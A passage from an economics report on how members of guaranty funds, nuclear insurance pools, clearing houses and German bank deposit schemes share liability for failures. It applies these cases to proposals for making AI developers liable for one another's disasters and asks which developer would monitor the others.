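In the earlier example, the largest insurer would save $30 million by giving up $500 million of premiums to other insurers in the fund. That is 6 cents on the dollar, so it would gain by giving up any business that earned less. If the customers instead went uninsured or moved to a company outside the fund, the survivors' total premiums would shrink too. The largest insurer would then save only 4 cents for each dollar it gave up, while a small insurer that halved its business would save nearly 6. So the formula gives large insurers no more reason to withdraw than small ones, and perhaps slightly less.

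Abramson and colleagues do not report separate results for large and small insurers, but their method requires insurers that operate in several states, which tend to be larger. These insurers can move business to other states. A local insurer can't easily leave the only state where it operates, and when a national company shrinks there, the local one becomes responsible for a larger share of the next failure.

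A survivor may also want to avoid too much exposure in one place. If the failed company insured many homes in a county, survivors will pay for a storm there through both their own policies and the fund. To test for this motive, Abramson and colleagues examined Sunshine State, a Florida insurer that went into liquidation in 2014 after it was found to have mistakenly counted about $5 million of expenses as assets. No major hurricane had struck Florida for nine years, so other insurers learned nothing new about storms from the failure.

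Before Sunshine State's liquidation, other insurers cancelled more policies in counties where it had been strong. A desire for smaller assessments alone would not explain this difference between counties, because assessments depend on an insurer's premiums across the whole state. In a county with exposure to the company one standard deviation above average, the cancellation rate was about 0.4 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly 3%. This small effect had faded by the time the company was in liquidation, as one would expect once the surviving insurers' share of the losses was becoming clear.

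The third motive, delay, is less plausible. Abramson and colleagues attribute the fall in premiums after liquidation to insurers wanting to postpone their payments. But in the example, an insurer that spreads $120 million over four years instead of three gains only about $3 million at 5% interest, and it must give up $500 million of premiums a year to do so. More likely, insurers that had already begun to withdraw did not return immediately, or they expected another failure and wanted to be liable for a smaller share of it.

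### New York pays first

In New York, the only state that bills home insurers in advance, Abramson and colleagues found no sign that insurers withdrew when another company failed. This supports their view that the timing of the bill matters, and it suggests that billing in advance might allow members to share liability without driving them away.

However, only three of the 48 failures affected New York. Payments there are also not quite as independent of failures as the comparison assumes, since insurers would still be billed if a large failure ran the fund down. Insurers may not worry about this in a state where the fund has never run very low. Any fund that faced claims many times its size would have to bill the surviving insurers afterwards.

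Insurers can also move business from one state to another far more easily than a company can leave its whole industry, as an AI developer would have to do to escape a national scheme such as Friedman's proposal. The results are therefore better evidence that unwelcome liability changes what firms do than of how many would leave.

### Penn Treaty

Some insurers could not avoid their bills by selling less, so they fought them. Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania company, sold long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home when people can no longer look after themselves. It was fairly small, with about 117,000 policyholders and $1.1 billion in assets in 2008, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Risks of Pricing New Insurance Products* (2018). Its failure was one of the most expensive that guaranty funds have faced.

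Customers usually buy these policies decades before they need care. Penn Treaty had assumed that many would stop paying premiums while still healthy, and so never make a claim. Fewer stopped paying than the company had expected, and those who stayed lived longer and needed more expensive care. Its investments also earned less than expected. It went into rehabilitation in January 2009, but a court did not order its liquidation until March 2017. By then, industry analysts put its eventual claims at nearly $4 billion and its assets at about $700 million, according to KFF Health News' *Why One Insurer’s Collapse Could Whack Insurers, Policyholders Across the Country*.

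State law treated long-term care cover as health insurance, so health insurers had to pay most of the bill. Anthem, the second-largest, expected to pay $253.8 million and Aetna, the third-largest, $231 million, together about a fifth of the $2.3 billion that the funds expected to collect. Blue Shield of California recorded a loss of nearly $41 million. Joseph Belth, an insurance scholar whom KFF Health News interviewed, said that almost none of the health insurers had ever sold long-term care policies.

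Health insurers would have made poor monitors of Penn Treaty because they had no power over it and no experience with its product. Shavell expected extended liability to work when the people who bear it can control the injurer. MetLife, Prudential and John Hancock did have experience with long-term care policies, but they made similar mistakes and stopped selling them because of losses. Insurers did not have enough data to see that their assumptions were wrong until the late 2000s, when Penn Treaty was already failing, so monitoring by peers who shared those assumptions would not have helped much.

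Once the company was in trouble, health insurers did take an interest in it, but mainly in who would pay. UnitedHealth and Aetna challenged the assessments, arguing that long-term care cover was more like life insurance. The Chicago Fed reports that health insurers' actions also slowed the liquidation, as did a lawsuit by insurance agents, who kept earning commissions while the company stayed open.

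The delay suited anyone who was waiting for a bill, but not all of Penn Treaty's customers. The company went on paying many claims in full, which used up money that might have gone to policyholders who fell ill later. By one estimate, half of the policyholders would have claims larger than the funds would cover. Legal and consulting fees also use up assets in a long receivership. It is hard to say how much of the final shortfall the delay caused, because most of the growth in Penn Treaty's liabilities came from correcting its earlier forecasts.

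It is also unclear whether the large insurers bore much of the cost in the end. Anthem told investors that it expected to recover most of its payment through surcharges on customers' premiums and tax credits. Some insurers were considering surcharges of up to 2% a year for several years. By Olson's measure, the largest members paid the most at first, because the formula was based on size, but they could pass much of that cost on.

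In December 2017, nine months after the liquidation order, the NAIC amended its model law. Under the new version, life insurers and health insurers each pay half the cost when a long-term care insurer fails, and health maintenance organisations, which provide care to members for a fixed fee, must also contribute. States then had to decide whether to adopt it. The change gave UnitedHealth and Aetna much of what they had argued for, but regulators also had their own reasons to spread the cost more widely, because other long-term care insurers were losing money too.

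An even split would have saved Aetna about $115 million on Penn Treaty, before any surcharges or tax credits. That gave Aetna a stronger reason to hire lawyers than a small health insurer had. But the small insurer's bill would have fallen by the same proportion, whether or not it had joined the effort. This is similar to Olson's example of property owners lobbying for a lower bill.

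## How did nuclear power, clearing houses and German banks divide the burden?

In a guaranty fund, insurers share the cost of failures but have no right to inspect one another. American nuclear operators, members of clearing houses and private German banks also pay for one another's failures, but each industry has a specialist body that checks its members, so no member has to decide whether to do the checking alone. The outcome depends on what that body can find out and whether it can make a member change its behavior.

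### A flat charge per reactor

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays for a nuclear accident in the United States. Reactor owners must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all reactors of 100 megawatts or more pay an equal charge per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety, adjusts the maximum charge for inflation. It set the maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in one year (NRC, 2023). At that yearly limit, an owner would take between six and seven years to pay the maximum.

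A 5% surcharge can raise each reactor's total to about $165.9 million, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). The NRC counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates. Their combined liability could reach $15.0 billion, or $15.8 billion with the surcharge.

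Constellation Energy describes its nuclear fleet as the nation's largest. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report for 2025, it would owe about $3.5 billion of the $15.8 billion, and at most $520 million in any one year. Its share is 22% of the total, or about 21 reactors' worth, while a company with a single reactor would owe about 1%.

Constellation would pay far more than anyone else, but it also owns about 22% of the reactors in the pool, so this isn't exploitation in Olson's sense. If anything, the formula favours large reactors. A 600-megawatt reactor pays the same as a 1,200-megawatt one, so it pays twice as much per megawatt of capacity. The charge also doesn't depend on how safely an owner runs its plant.

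The scheme also differs from residual liability, which falls on the other members only once the firm at fault has nothing left. Under Price-Anderson, the owner at fault pays the same charge per reactor as everyone else once the site's insurance runs out. The law limits total liability to about $16.3 billion, although Congress could raise more money from the industry afterwards. A company with one reactor therefore owes up to $166 million for harm to the public, whether the accident happens at its own plant or another company's. The charge gives it as much reason to care about safety at other plants as at its own, although it has other reasons to fear an accident of its own, such as losing the plant.

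### Is the charge large enough to pay for monitoring?

Suppose that inspections halved the yearly chance of a worst-case accident somewhere in the United States, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. They would save the industry an average of $7.9 million a year in charges, enough to pay for about 30 inspectors at $250,000 each. Constellation would save $1.75 million of that and the owner of a single reactor about $83,000, so Constellation might hire a few inspectors on its own, but the smaller company would hire none.

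Public anger after an accident could cost reactor owners much more than the Price-Anderson charge. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $50 a megawatt-hour earns about $394 million a year. If an accident elsewhere led the government to close it for a year, its owner would lose more than twice the maximum charge, and within a year instead of over six. The risk is realistic, since Germany permanently closed eight reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

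The history also suggests that liability was the weaker motive. Congress introduced the shared charge in 1975, with a maximum of only $5 million per reactor, but utilities did not create a common inspector until 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Congress first raised the charge substantially in 1988, to $63 million, almost a decade after the inspector started work.

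### How the nuclear institute presses weak operators

That inspector is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the belief among utility executives after Three Mile Island that a serious accident at any company's plant could ruin all the companies.

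The institute sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. The team watches operators at work, interviews them and goes through the plant's records, then discusses its findings with the plant's managers. The institute rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

The institute doesn't publish these ratings, but the chief executives learn one another's results when they meet each year. Rees describes the embarrassment this causes as one of the institute's main tools. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the people whose businesses it is endangering, and they can usually explain how they solved the same problem.

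Members fund the institute through dues and lend it staff. This largely removes the volunteer's dilemma, since nobody has to wait for Constellation to send inspectors to a small utility's plant. The institute also inspects the largest member, so the dominant firm doesn't go unmonitored as it did in the five-firm example.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. The institute had criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years without much effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter, and the company's chief executive retired within months.

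Philadelphia Electric shows that a weak member can also be a large one. It served a major city and owned a second nuclear plant, at Limerick, so it was not a small utility free riding on bigger ones. In this case, years of criticism from its peers had less effect than a single order from the regulator. The peers mattered more after the order, when the company had to persuade others that it had changed. Rees therefore saw the NRC's power to close plants as an important source of the institute's influence.

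US plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, since a plant that breaks down less often sells more electricity.

### The insurer behind the institute

Operators also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Price-Anderson covers harm to the public, whereas NEIL pays for decontamination and damage to the operators' plants. Constellation has $1.5 billion of this cover at each site, and the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion.

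NEIL can charge its members extra if its losses are unusually heavy. Constellation could owe up to about $297 million a year, according to its annual report, but NEIL has not made such a charge since it was formed in 1973. It has instead been returning money to its members, and Constellation's share was $59 million in 2023, $44 million in 2024 and an estimated $114 million in 2025.

NEIL supports the institute by requiring policyholders to be members and by considering the institute's ratings when setting premiums. The owner of a badly run plant can therefore pay more every year, even without an accident. The Price-Anderson charge has no such effect, because it is the same for the best and worst operators and nobody pays it until after a disaster.

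The distributions give members another reason to care about one another's plants. If better maintenance across the industry added 5% to a distribution the size of 2025's, Constellation would gain $5.7 million. That is more than three times what it would save in Price-Anderson charges if inspections halved the chance of a worst-case accident. Ordinary breakdowns and fires also happen often enough for managers to notice the savings from preventing them, while a catastrophe may not happen during their careers.

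NEIL also guards against members that cannot pay by requiring each to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide another assurance, such as a letter of credit or a deposit. Under this rule, the 5% firm in the five-firm example, which has only $2 billion, would have to find a guarantor before it could join.

### One trader and 166 members

When two traders in a financial market agree a deal, a clearing house buys from the seller and sells to the buyer, so it takes on the risk that either of them goes bankrupt. It makes each member deposit collateral, called margin, and demands more when prices move against that member. If a member still cannot pay, the clearing house first uses that member's margin and its contribution to a shared default fund. The clearing house then pays a certain amount itself, and the other members' contributions cover the rest.

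Nasdaq Clearing, in Stockholm, runs such a system for the Nordic electricity market. In 2018 one of its members was Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded with his own money. Norwegian tax records for 2016 showed that he paid more tax than anyone else in the country, according to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), an account by FIA, a trade association for the derivatives industry.

Aas had made a very large bet on the gap between German and Nordic electricity prices, and would lose money if it widened. On 10 September 2018, heavy rain pushed down prices in the Nordic countries, which depend on hydroelectric dams, while a jump in the cost of carbon permits pushed German prices up. The gap widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour in a day. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq's margin for this kind of position covered a change of about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further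 information regarding Member Default* (2018).

Aas could not meet the demand for more margin, and the clearing house declared him in default the next morning. It sold his portfolio in a closed auction. The loss exceeded his margin and his contribution to the default fund by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this and the other members paid €107 million, about two-thirds of the fund.

The members then had two business days to refill the fund, or Nasdaq might have declared them in default too. Fortum, a Finnish utility, owed about €20 million, or 19% of the total (Karagiannopoulos and Solsvik, *Energy firms, Nasdaq to prop up power market after trader default*, Reuters). Norway's state-owned Statkraft confirmed it owed €5 million. The market had 166 members, so an equal split would have cost each of them about €650,000.

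Both are large Nordic energy companies, yet one paid four times as much as the other. European rules require contributions to reflect each member's exposure in the clearing house, which can differ greatly from the size of its business. Aas, the member that failed, had a portfolio that accounted for less than 5% of the margin Nasdaq held in this market. Covering its losses still used up most of the fund, so a member that is small by the measure that sets its contribution can still put the others at serious risk.

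### What the monitor overlooked

The members had left the monitoring to Nasdaq, which had powers that guaranty-fund insurers lack. It could see every member's positions, demand more margin and refuse to admit a trader. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, concluded that Nasdaq had not used those powers well. According to the regulator's *Varning och sanktionsavgift* (2021), Nasdaq's minimum capital requirement depended only on a member's category, regardless of the risks the member took, and Nasdaq set no limit on those risks.

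Nasdaq checked members' finances once a year, using their latest published accounts. It also checked daily whether they met their obligations, and argued that this was the best way to notice a member in difficulty. But Aas met every margin call in the week before his default, even though the price gap widened on all five trading days, by €2.65 in total. A monitor that only checks whether members pay on time will learn about a dangerous position too late to shrink it.

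Aas was the only private individual among the commodity members. Nasdaq pointed out that its website listed the members, so the others could have known he was one, but the list would not have shown how large his bet was. Fortum had about €30 million in the default fund and a strong reason to ask. But electricity companies also trade against one another, and a clearing house that revealed rivals' positions would soon have trouble keeping its members.

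The way the loss was divided may also have weakened the monitoring. Suppose closer checks would have cost €1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of such a default from 2% to 1%. They would have saved €1.14 million a year on average, more than they cost. But Nasdaq's share of the saving would have been only €70,000 and Fortum's about €200,000, so neither would have paid for the checks just to avoid its own share of the loss. Nasdaq also had its reputation and its licence to protect, and these were probably worth far more to it than €7 million.

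### Complaints and new rules

Members were ["outraged"](Thursfield (2018), in *Clearing members outraged by single trader default at Nasdaq*), as the trade press put it.

At a conference the following month, Chris Perkins of Citigroup objected that the rest of the market had paid for one trader's bet. "That's not defaulter pays," he said. Jeff Sprecher, who runs Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), questioned whether an individual should have been a direct member. Most clearing houses would have made Aas trade through a bank or broker, which would have had money at risk and reason to watch him.

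Others at the conference criticised the auction, to which Nasdaq had invited only four members. Fortum bid and lost. Bidders in such an auction want a low price, but they also pay part of the shortfall, which a low price increases. If a member with Fortum's 19% share wins by bidding €10 million less than it was willing to pay, it saves €10 million and adds only €1.9 million to its own share of the shortfall. More bidders would make it harder to win with a low bid. One of ICE's clearing houses presses members to bid by using the contributions of those that don't before the contributions of those that do.

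Nasdaq changed its rules in ways that moved risk away from the members as a group:

- It added SEK 200 million (about €19 million) of its own money, to be used before the members' fund. This was meant to last 90 days, but Nasdaq Clearing (2018) extended it until further notice.
- It raised margins, and in January 2019 it introduced a further charge on accounts that would lose heavily in extreme conditions. Nasdaq Clearing's *Stress Margin Add-on* (2019) describes this as shifting risk from the members collectively to the account holder.
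- It began sending members an annual questionnaire about their finances and operations in late 2018, and stopped accepting private individuals after September 2019.

The higher margins probably matter more than Nasdaq's extra capital. Even with that capital, the members would still pay around €90 million if the same loss happened again. But a trader who has to put up more money for a large position will either take a smaller one or leave less of any loss for others to pay. This partly replaces monitoring, without anyone having to judge the trader's character.

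Nasdaq also offered members some relief from the cost of refilling the fund, in proportion to what each had paid, and promised to share any money recovered from Aas the same way. The regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq SEK 300 million, which Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), an administrative appeal court, reduced to SEK 250 million. Nasdaq argued in court that the regulator had reviewed its membership rules in 2014, 2015 and 2018 without finding a breach. The regulator replied that those reviews had not approved the rules, which stayed in place until a member defaulted.

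### Greensill Bank

Germany's private banks have two layers of deposit protection. A compulsory scheme covers up to €100,000 per depositor, and a voluntary fund run by the banks' own association covers much of the amount above that. The association's auditors examine its members. To join the fund, a bank must belong to the auditing body and be rated at least BBB+ in its rating system, according to the fund's by-laws, the Bundesverband deutscher Banken's *Statut des Einlagensicherungsfonds* (2023).

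Greensill Bank, in Bremen, belonged to both schemes. It used customers' deposits to buy companies' unpaid invoices, so the companies got their money early. Much of this business was with the GFG Alliance, a group of metals and energy companies controlled by the Gupta family. The bank's assets grew from €666 million at the end of 2018 to about €4.5 billion two years later.

On 3 March 2021, BaFin, the German financial regulator, closed Greensill Bank to customers. Investigators could not confirm that invoices the bank claimed to have bought from GFG existed. The bank had about €3 billion of insured deposits. The compulsory scheme was expected to cover a third of this and the voluntary fund the rest, about €2 billion, according to a source quoted in BloombergQuint's *Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank Face Collateral Damage From Greensill*.

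Other banks, including Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank, had to refill both funds, though these two said they had no direct exposure to Greensill. Neither has published what it paid for this failure. Commerzbank reported €402 million of compulsory contributions for the first nine months of 2021, less than the year before, but that figure combines several levies. A bank that provided 20% of the voluntary fund's income would eventually bear €400 million of the €2 billion, and one that provided 1% would bear €20 million.

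### A warning one year early

The fund's auditors began a routine examination of Greensill in April 2019 and finished in March 2020. On 3 March 2020, exactly a year before the bank closed, they warned BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, in writing about Greensill's heavy dependence on GFG. They had also ordered the bank to reduce its risks. These dates come from the German government's answers to questions in parliament, *Nachfragen zu den Vorkommnissen bei der Bremer Greensill Bank AG* (Bundesregierung, 2021).

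The banks' monitor identified the right problem at Greensill, which Nasdaq failed to do with Aas, but its examination was slow. If the bank grew at a steady rate, it more than doubled in size during the eleven months of the examination. The auditors had also been more lenient earlier. Greensill told BaFin that they had eased a previous set of conditions in January 2018 because the bank had made progress in correcting its faults. BaFin and the Bundesbank agreed at the time that it had improved.

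The public authorities then took another year to act. BaFin had started watching the bank more closely in January 2020, after press reports about the Greensill group. It set up a task force in July and ordered a special audit by the accounting firm KPMG in September. The government said BaFin needed to prepare carefully because its measures had to stand up in court.

This delay was expensive. If the bank had stayed the size it was at the end of 2018, the two schemes would have owed less than a quarter of what they eventually did. The auditors could impose conditions but evidently could not make the bank small enough in time. The fund's strongest threat would be to stop protecting new deposits, but that might well start a run on the bank and leave the fund to pay for existing deposits.

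The association later reformed the fund by lowering its coverage limits. From January 2023, it protected up to €5 million for each private depositor and €50 million for each company. The limits fell to €3 million and €30 million in 2025, and will fall to €1 million and €10 million in 2030. Lower limits reduce what the surviving banks have to pay and give a company with a large deposit more reason to ask where its money is going. They don't shorten the time between an auditor's warning and a regulator's decision.

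### How the three compare

| | US nuclear power | Nordic power clearing | German private banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How members divide the cost | Equal charge per reactor | By exposure, after the clearing house's own capital | Contributions to two funds |
| Largest known share | 22% (Constellation) | 19% (Fortum) | Not published |
| Who monitors | The institute, NEIL and the NRC | Nasdaq Clearing | The association's auditors and BaFin |
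| Who can stop a dangerous member | The NRC | Nasdaq Clearing | BaFin |

Size, measured in reactors or exposure, largely determined who paid in nuclear power and clearing houses, but it didn't determine who monitored in any of the three industries. Constellation, Fortum and Deutsche Bank all had more at stake than most members, but they relied on a common monitor instead of inspecting their partners themselves. Olson's prediction about large members therefore depends on whether a group has a way to make everyone contribute to monitoring.

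A common monitor did not guarantee good monitoring. Nasdaq failed to recognise the danger Aas posed, though it could have stopped him. At Greensill, the German auditors saw the danger but lacked the power to stop it. The nuclear institute has had the most success, but it works alongside a regulator that can close a plant, and its members fear losing their whole industry. Its record is therefore weak evidence that shared liability would be enough without that regulator and that fear.

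## Would a dominant AI developer carry the monitoring burden?

AI developers are not yet liable for one another's disasters, so nobody knows how they would behave if they were. The largest of today's developers seems unlikely to do most of the monitoring, although Olson's theory suggests that it would. Which developer is largest depends on the measure, and at least three are strong enough that each could wait for another to act. Any of them would also struggle to inspect a rival's work closely.

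### Three plans for sharing the cost

Friedman compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion. Under his plan, the other developers would normally start paying when the one at fault ran out of money. He allows for them to start earlier, for example at a fixed sum, because bankruptcy could itself do harm. The developer might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner.

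That exception would help a leading developer more than a small one, since a leader is more likely to seem too valuable to lose. Suppose a developer with $60 billion causes $100 billion of damage. If it must spend all its own money first, the others owe $40 billion. If they start paying once the damage passes $20 billion, they owe $80 billion. This would double their reason to monitor the developer, but cut the developer's own reason to be careful to a third, because it would lose $20 billion instead of $60 billion.

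Economists call this second effect moral hazard. Friedman suggests making the developer repay the group over time, or denying it government grants. He also points out that the public already bears the cost when a developer can't pay, and that his plan would shift that cost to the other developers, who could press the developer to take more care.

He expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps to insure one another, as many of the largest US law firms do. He also expects them to share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A developer now gains little from inventing such a tool because rivals can copy it, but a developer liable for its rivals' accidents would want them to copy it.

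In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account of the plan, Friedman leaves to his full paper the question of who would have to join. Neither account considers what would happen if one developer were much larger than the rest. That would depend partly on who had to join, because everyone else's share of the liability would shrink if the law also counted Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to other developers.

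*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rare disasters. The developers would therefore share the losses that need the least monitoring, because a developer whose chatbot keeps making expensive mistakes loses customers and so already has a reason to fix it. But frequent small losses would give the pool regular evidence about who is careless, which a group that pays only for catastrophes would lack.

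The third plan borrows more directly from nuclear power. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed that developers alone should be liable for AI catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, and that the law should cap their total liability and require insurance. He thought raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

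Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, filled in the details. The requirement would cover only the few most advanced developers, and each would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more. Insurers told him that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of it, at 6–10% of the sum insured per year. Above about $500 million, he expects the market to fail. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, or the government would make insurance companies create a joint one. (Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though it did not fund the paper.)

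Trout also points out that a large developer such as Google could avoid the group by insuring itself through a subsidiary, known as a captive. He expects the largest developers would use captives if the law accepted them. They would then have no stake in how the others behaved and would not take on the burden of monitoring them, so Trout would bar captives.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that developers would form a pool voluntarily. It finds pools most plausible in industries whose members face similar AI risks. Government cover can absorb the largest losses but, according to the paper, is likely to have little political support until a disaster happens. Trout and colleagues favour combining a pool with government cover, so that the industry pays first and the government covers the excess. The government could demand something from the developers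 in return.

All these plans depend on courts holding developers liable. Friedman concedes that residual liability would have little effect if courts rarely did so, because there would be few unpaid judgments to share. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make the same point about insurance.

### Who is the largest?

Friedman's formula uses computing power, AI revenue and model size, while Trout was more interested in who could pay. The next table compares five developers and gives their computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit.

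| Developer | AI revenue | Computing power in use, end of 2025 | Public models | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion in 2025; $81 billion a year by November 2026 | Probably over 1 million | Among the strongest | Worth $965 billion in May 2026, but making large losses |
| OpenAI | $13 billion in 2025 (forecast) | 1–3 million | Among the strongest | Sought money at a value of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026 |
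| Google | No separate figure | An unknown part of the 5 million it owns | Among the strongest | Very high |
| Meta | No separate figure | Unknown; it owns perhaps 1.7 million | Behind the leaders | Very high |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | $0.1 billion a year in late 2024 | Under 2 million | Behind the leaders | Uncertain; xAI owned most of its chips |

A ranking of AI developers by revenue can quickly go out of date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026) gives the November run rate, along with the company's warning that growth may slow sharply.

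Guaranty funds split their bills in proportion to insurers' premiums from the preceding year. If AI developers did the same with revenue, and OpenAI met its forecast, OpenAI would owe 74% of any bill it split with Anthropic in 2026. That split might have been fair a year earlier. Google and Meta pose a different problem, because they earn most of their money from advertising. AI helps select the adverts, so their AI revenue could be small or enormous, depending on the definition.

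Computing power is also hard to count. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably used more than 1 million, and OpenAI used significantly more than that, which leaves fewer than 2 million for xAI. Epoch AI separately estimates that Google owns about 5 million, or a quarter of the world's total. Google and Meta together own about a third, so Meta owns roughly a twelfth, or 1.7 million.

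But Google rents much of its computing power to other companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI. If the formula counted the chips each developer owned, Google would owe about three times as much as Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic would owe almost nothing. They would owe a large part of the bill if it counted the chips each developer used. Chip use is a better measure of risk, but developers would have to report it. Epoch AI has to estimate it from power capacity, financial filings and analysts' reports.

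Friedman would measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. This is the weakest of his three measures, partly because developers often keep the number secret. He also warns that a rule based on a fixed number of parameters could miss new designs that are dangerous at smaller sizes, and the same objection applies to using parameters to set liability shares.

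In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google and Meta easily could, because their net assets were in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main assets were software and skilled staff. Investors might give them the money, or might panic.

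Trout's doubt still applies, though the sums have grown. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, up from about $60 billion when Trout was writing. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, put its losses for the year at more than $80 billion. A company that depends on new investment can pay a large bill while investors trust it, but a disaster it caused might end that trust.

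Google therefore ranks first by computing power owned and is among the richest. OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic by computing power used, and Anthropic may now lead in sales of AI. Under a formula that combined these measures, the group would probably have several large members and no dominant one. Adjusting the weights could change the order, so each developer would have a reason to lobby for the measure on which it looks small.

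### Wealth, stake and skill

The three qualities that make a member pay more than its partners point to different AI developers.

A disaster as expensive as the pandemic would bankrupt every AI developer. Google and Meta have the most wealth, so they would lose the most and have more reason to monitor than a formula based on AI revenue would predict.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the most at stake in AI safety, because if an accident led governments to restrict AI, Google and Meta would still have their advertising. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would spend on monitoring, since companies list their risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

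A large enough difference in stake can outweigh a difference in wealth. In the model of voluntary contributions, suppose a rich developer has 3 units of wealth, a poorer one has 1, and the poorer one's preference for the public good (α) is 1. If the rich developer's preference is a quarter as strong, each contributes a third of a unit. If it is a fifth as strong, the poorer developer contributes 75% of the total. So even if Google were three times as rich as Anthropic, Anthropic could do most of the monitoring if its preference for the public good were five times as strong.

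The third quality is skill. The developers with the strongest models probably know best which dangers to look for, which again favours Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over Meta and SpaceX. Meta can afford to hire inspectors but has a smaller stake in AI, so it could well free ride on the leaders. SpaceX also has a large rocket and satellite business that would survive restrictions on AI.

Google has an unusual advantage in monitoring Anthropic because, according to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. A supplier knows how much computing power its customer buys, though not necessarily how the customer uses it. It can also threaten to cut off supply, a stronger sanction than most rivals have.

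Google and Amazon also hold stakes in Anthropic worth billions of dollars, as Ehsan notes. Suppose a disaster would wipe out an investor's $50 billion stake. If monitoring cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it saves the investor $50 million a year on average, whatever the investor's share of the liability. But investors also profit from fast growth, so they might not want to slow Anthropic down.

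Such ties cover only part of the industry. Google would have no similar hold over SpaceX if SpaceX kept using its own chips, and Google doesn't rent most of its computing power from any other company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which might not be members of the group. The companies best placed to monitor OpenAI might therefore not be liable for its accidents.

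### Three leaders instead of one

Suppose a formula gave five developers liability shares of 30%, 30%, 25%, 10% and 5%. As in the earlier five-firm example, a disaster leaves $100 billion unpaid, and watching a developer cuts its yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Watching one of the 30% developers would then save the other 30% developer $42.9 million a year and the 25% developer $35.7 million.

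If monitoring one developer cost $45 million a year, no member of the group with three leaders would monitor any other. In the earlier example, a firm with a 50% share monitored all four of its partners at that price. Replacing one dominant member with three leaders can therefore reduce monitoring, even though it spreads the liability more evenly.

If watching a developer cost $30 million, every developer would have two partners that gained by watching it, and each could wait for the other to do it. The two largest would save $40 million each if either watched the 25% developer. If they decided independently, as in the volunteer's dilemma among equals, the 25% developer would go unwatched 56% of the time. The 10% developer, whose partners have less to gain, would go unwatched 81% of the time.

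In practice, the three leaders could talk to each other. Each would notice if another stopped contributing, so they are what Olson called an intermediate group. They could take turns inspecting or hire a common inspector. If the four partners of a 30% developer split a $45 million inspection by liability share, the other 30% developer would pay $19.3 million and save $42.9 million. The leaders would still pay most of the cost, but no single developer would pay all of it.

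The danger of waiting also depends on how much monitoring reduces the chance of disaster. If watching a 30% developer cut its chance of disaster by one percentage point, the other 30% developer would save $429 million and the 25% developer $357 million. If monitoring cost $45 million, the chance that neither would monitor would be about 1%. Developers that take catastrophic risk seriously should therefore find it easier to organise monitoring than developers that think it remote.

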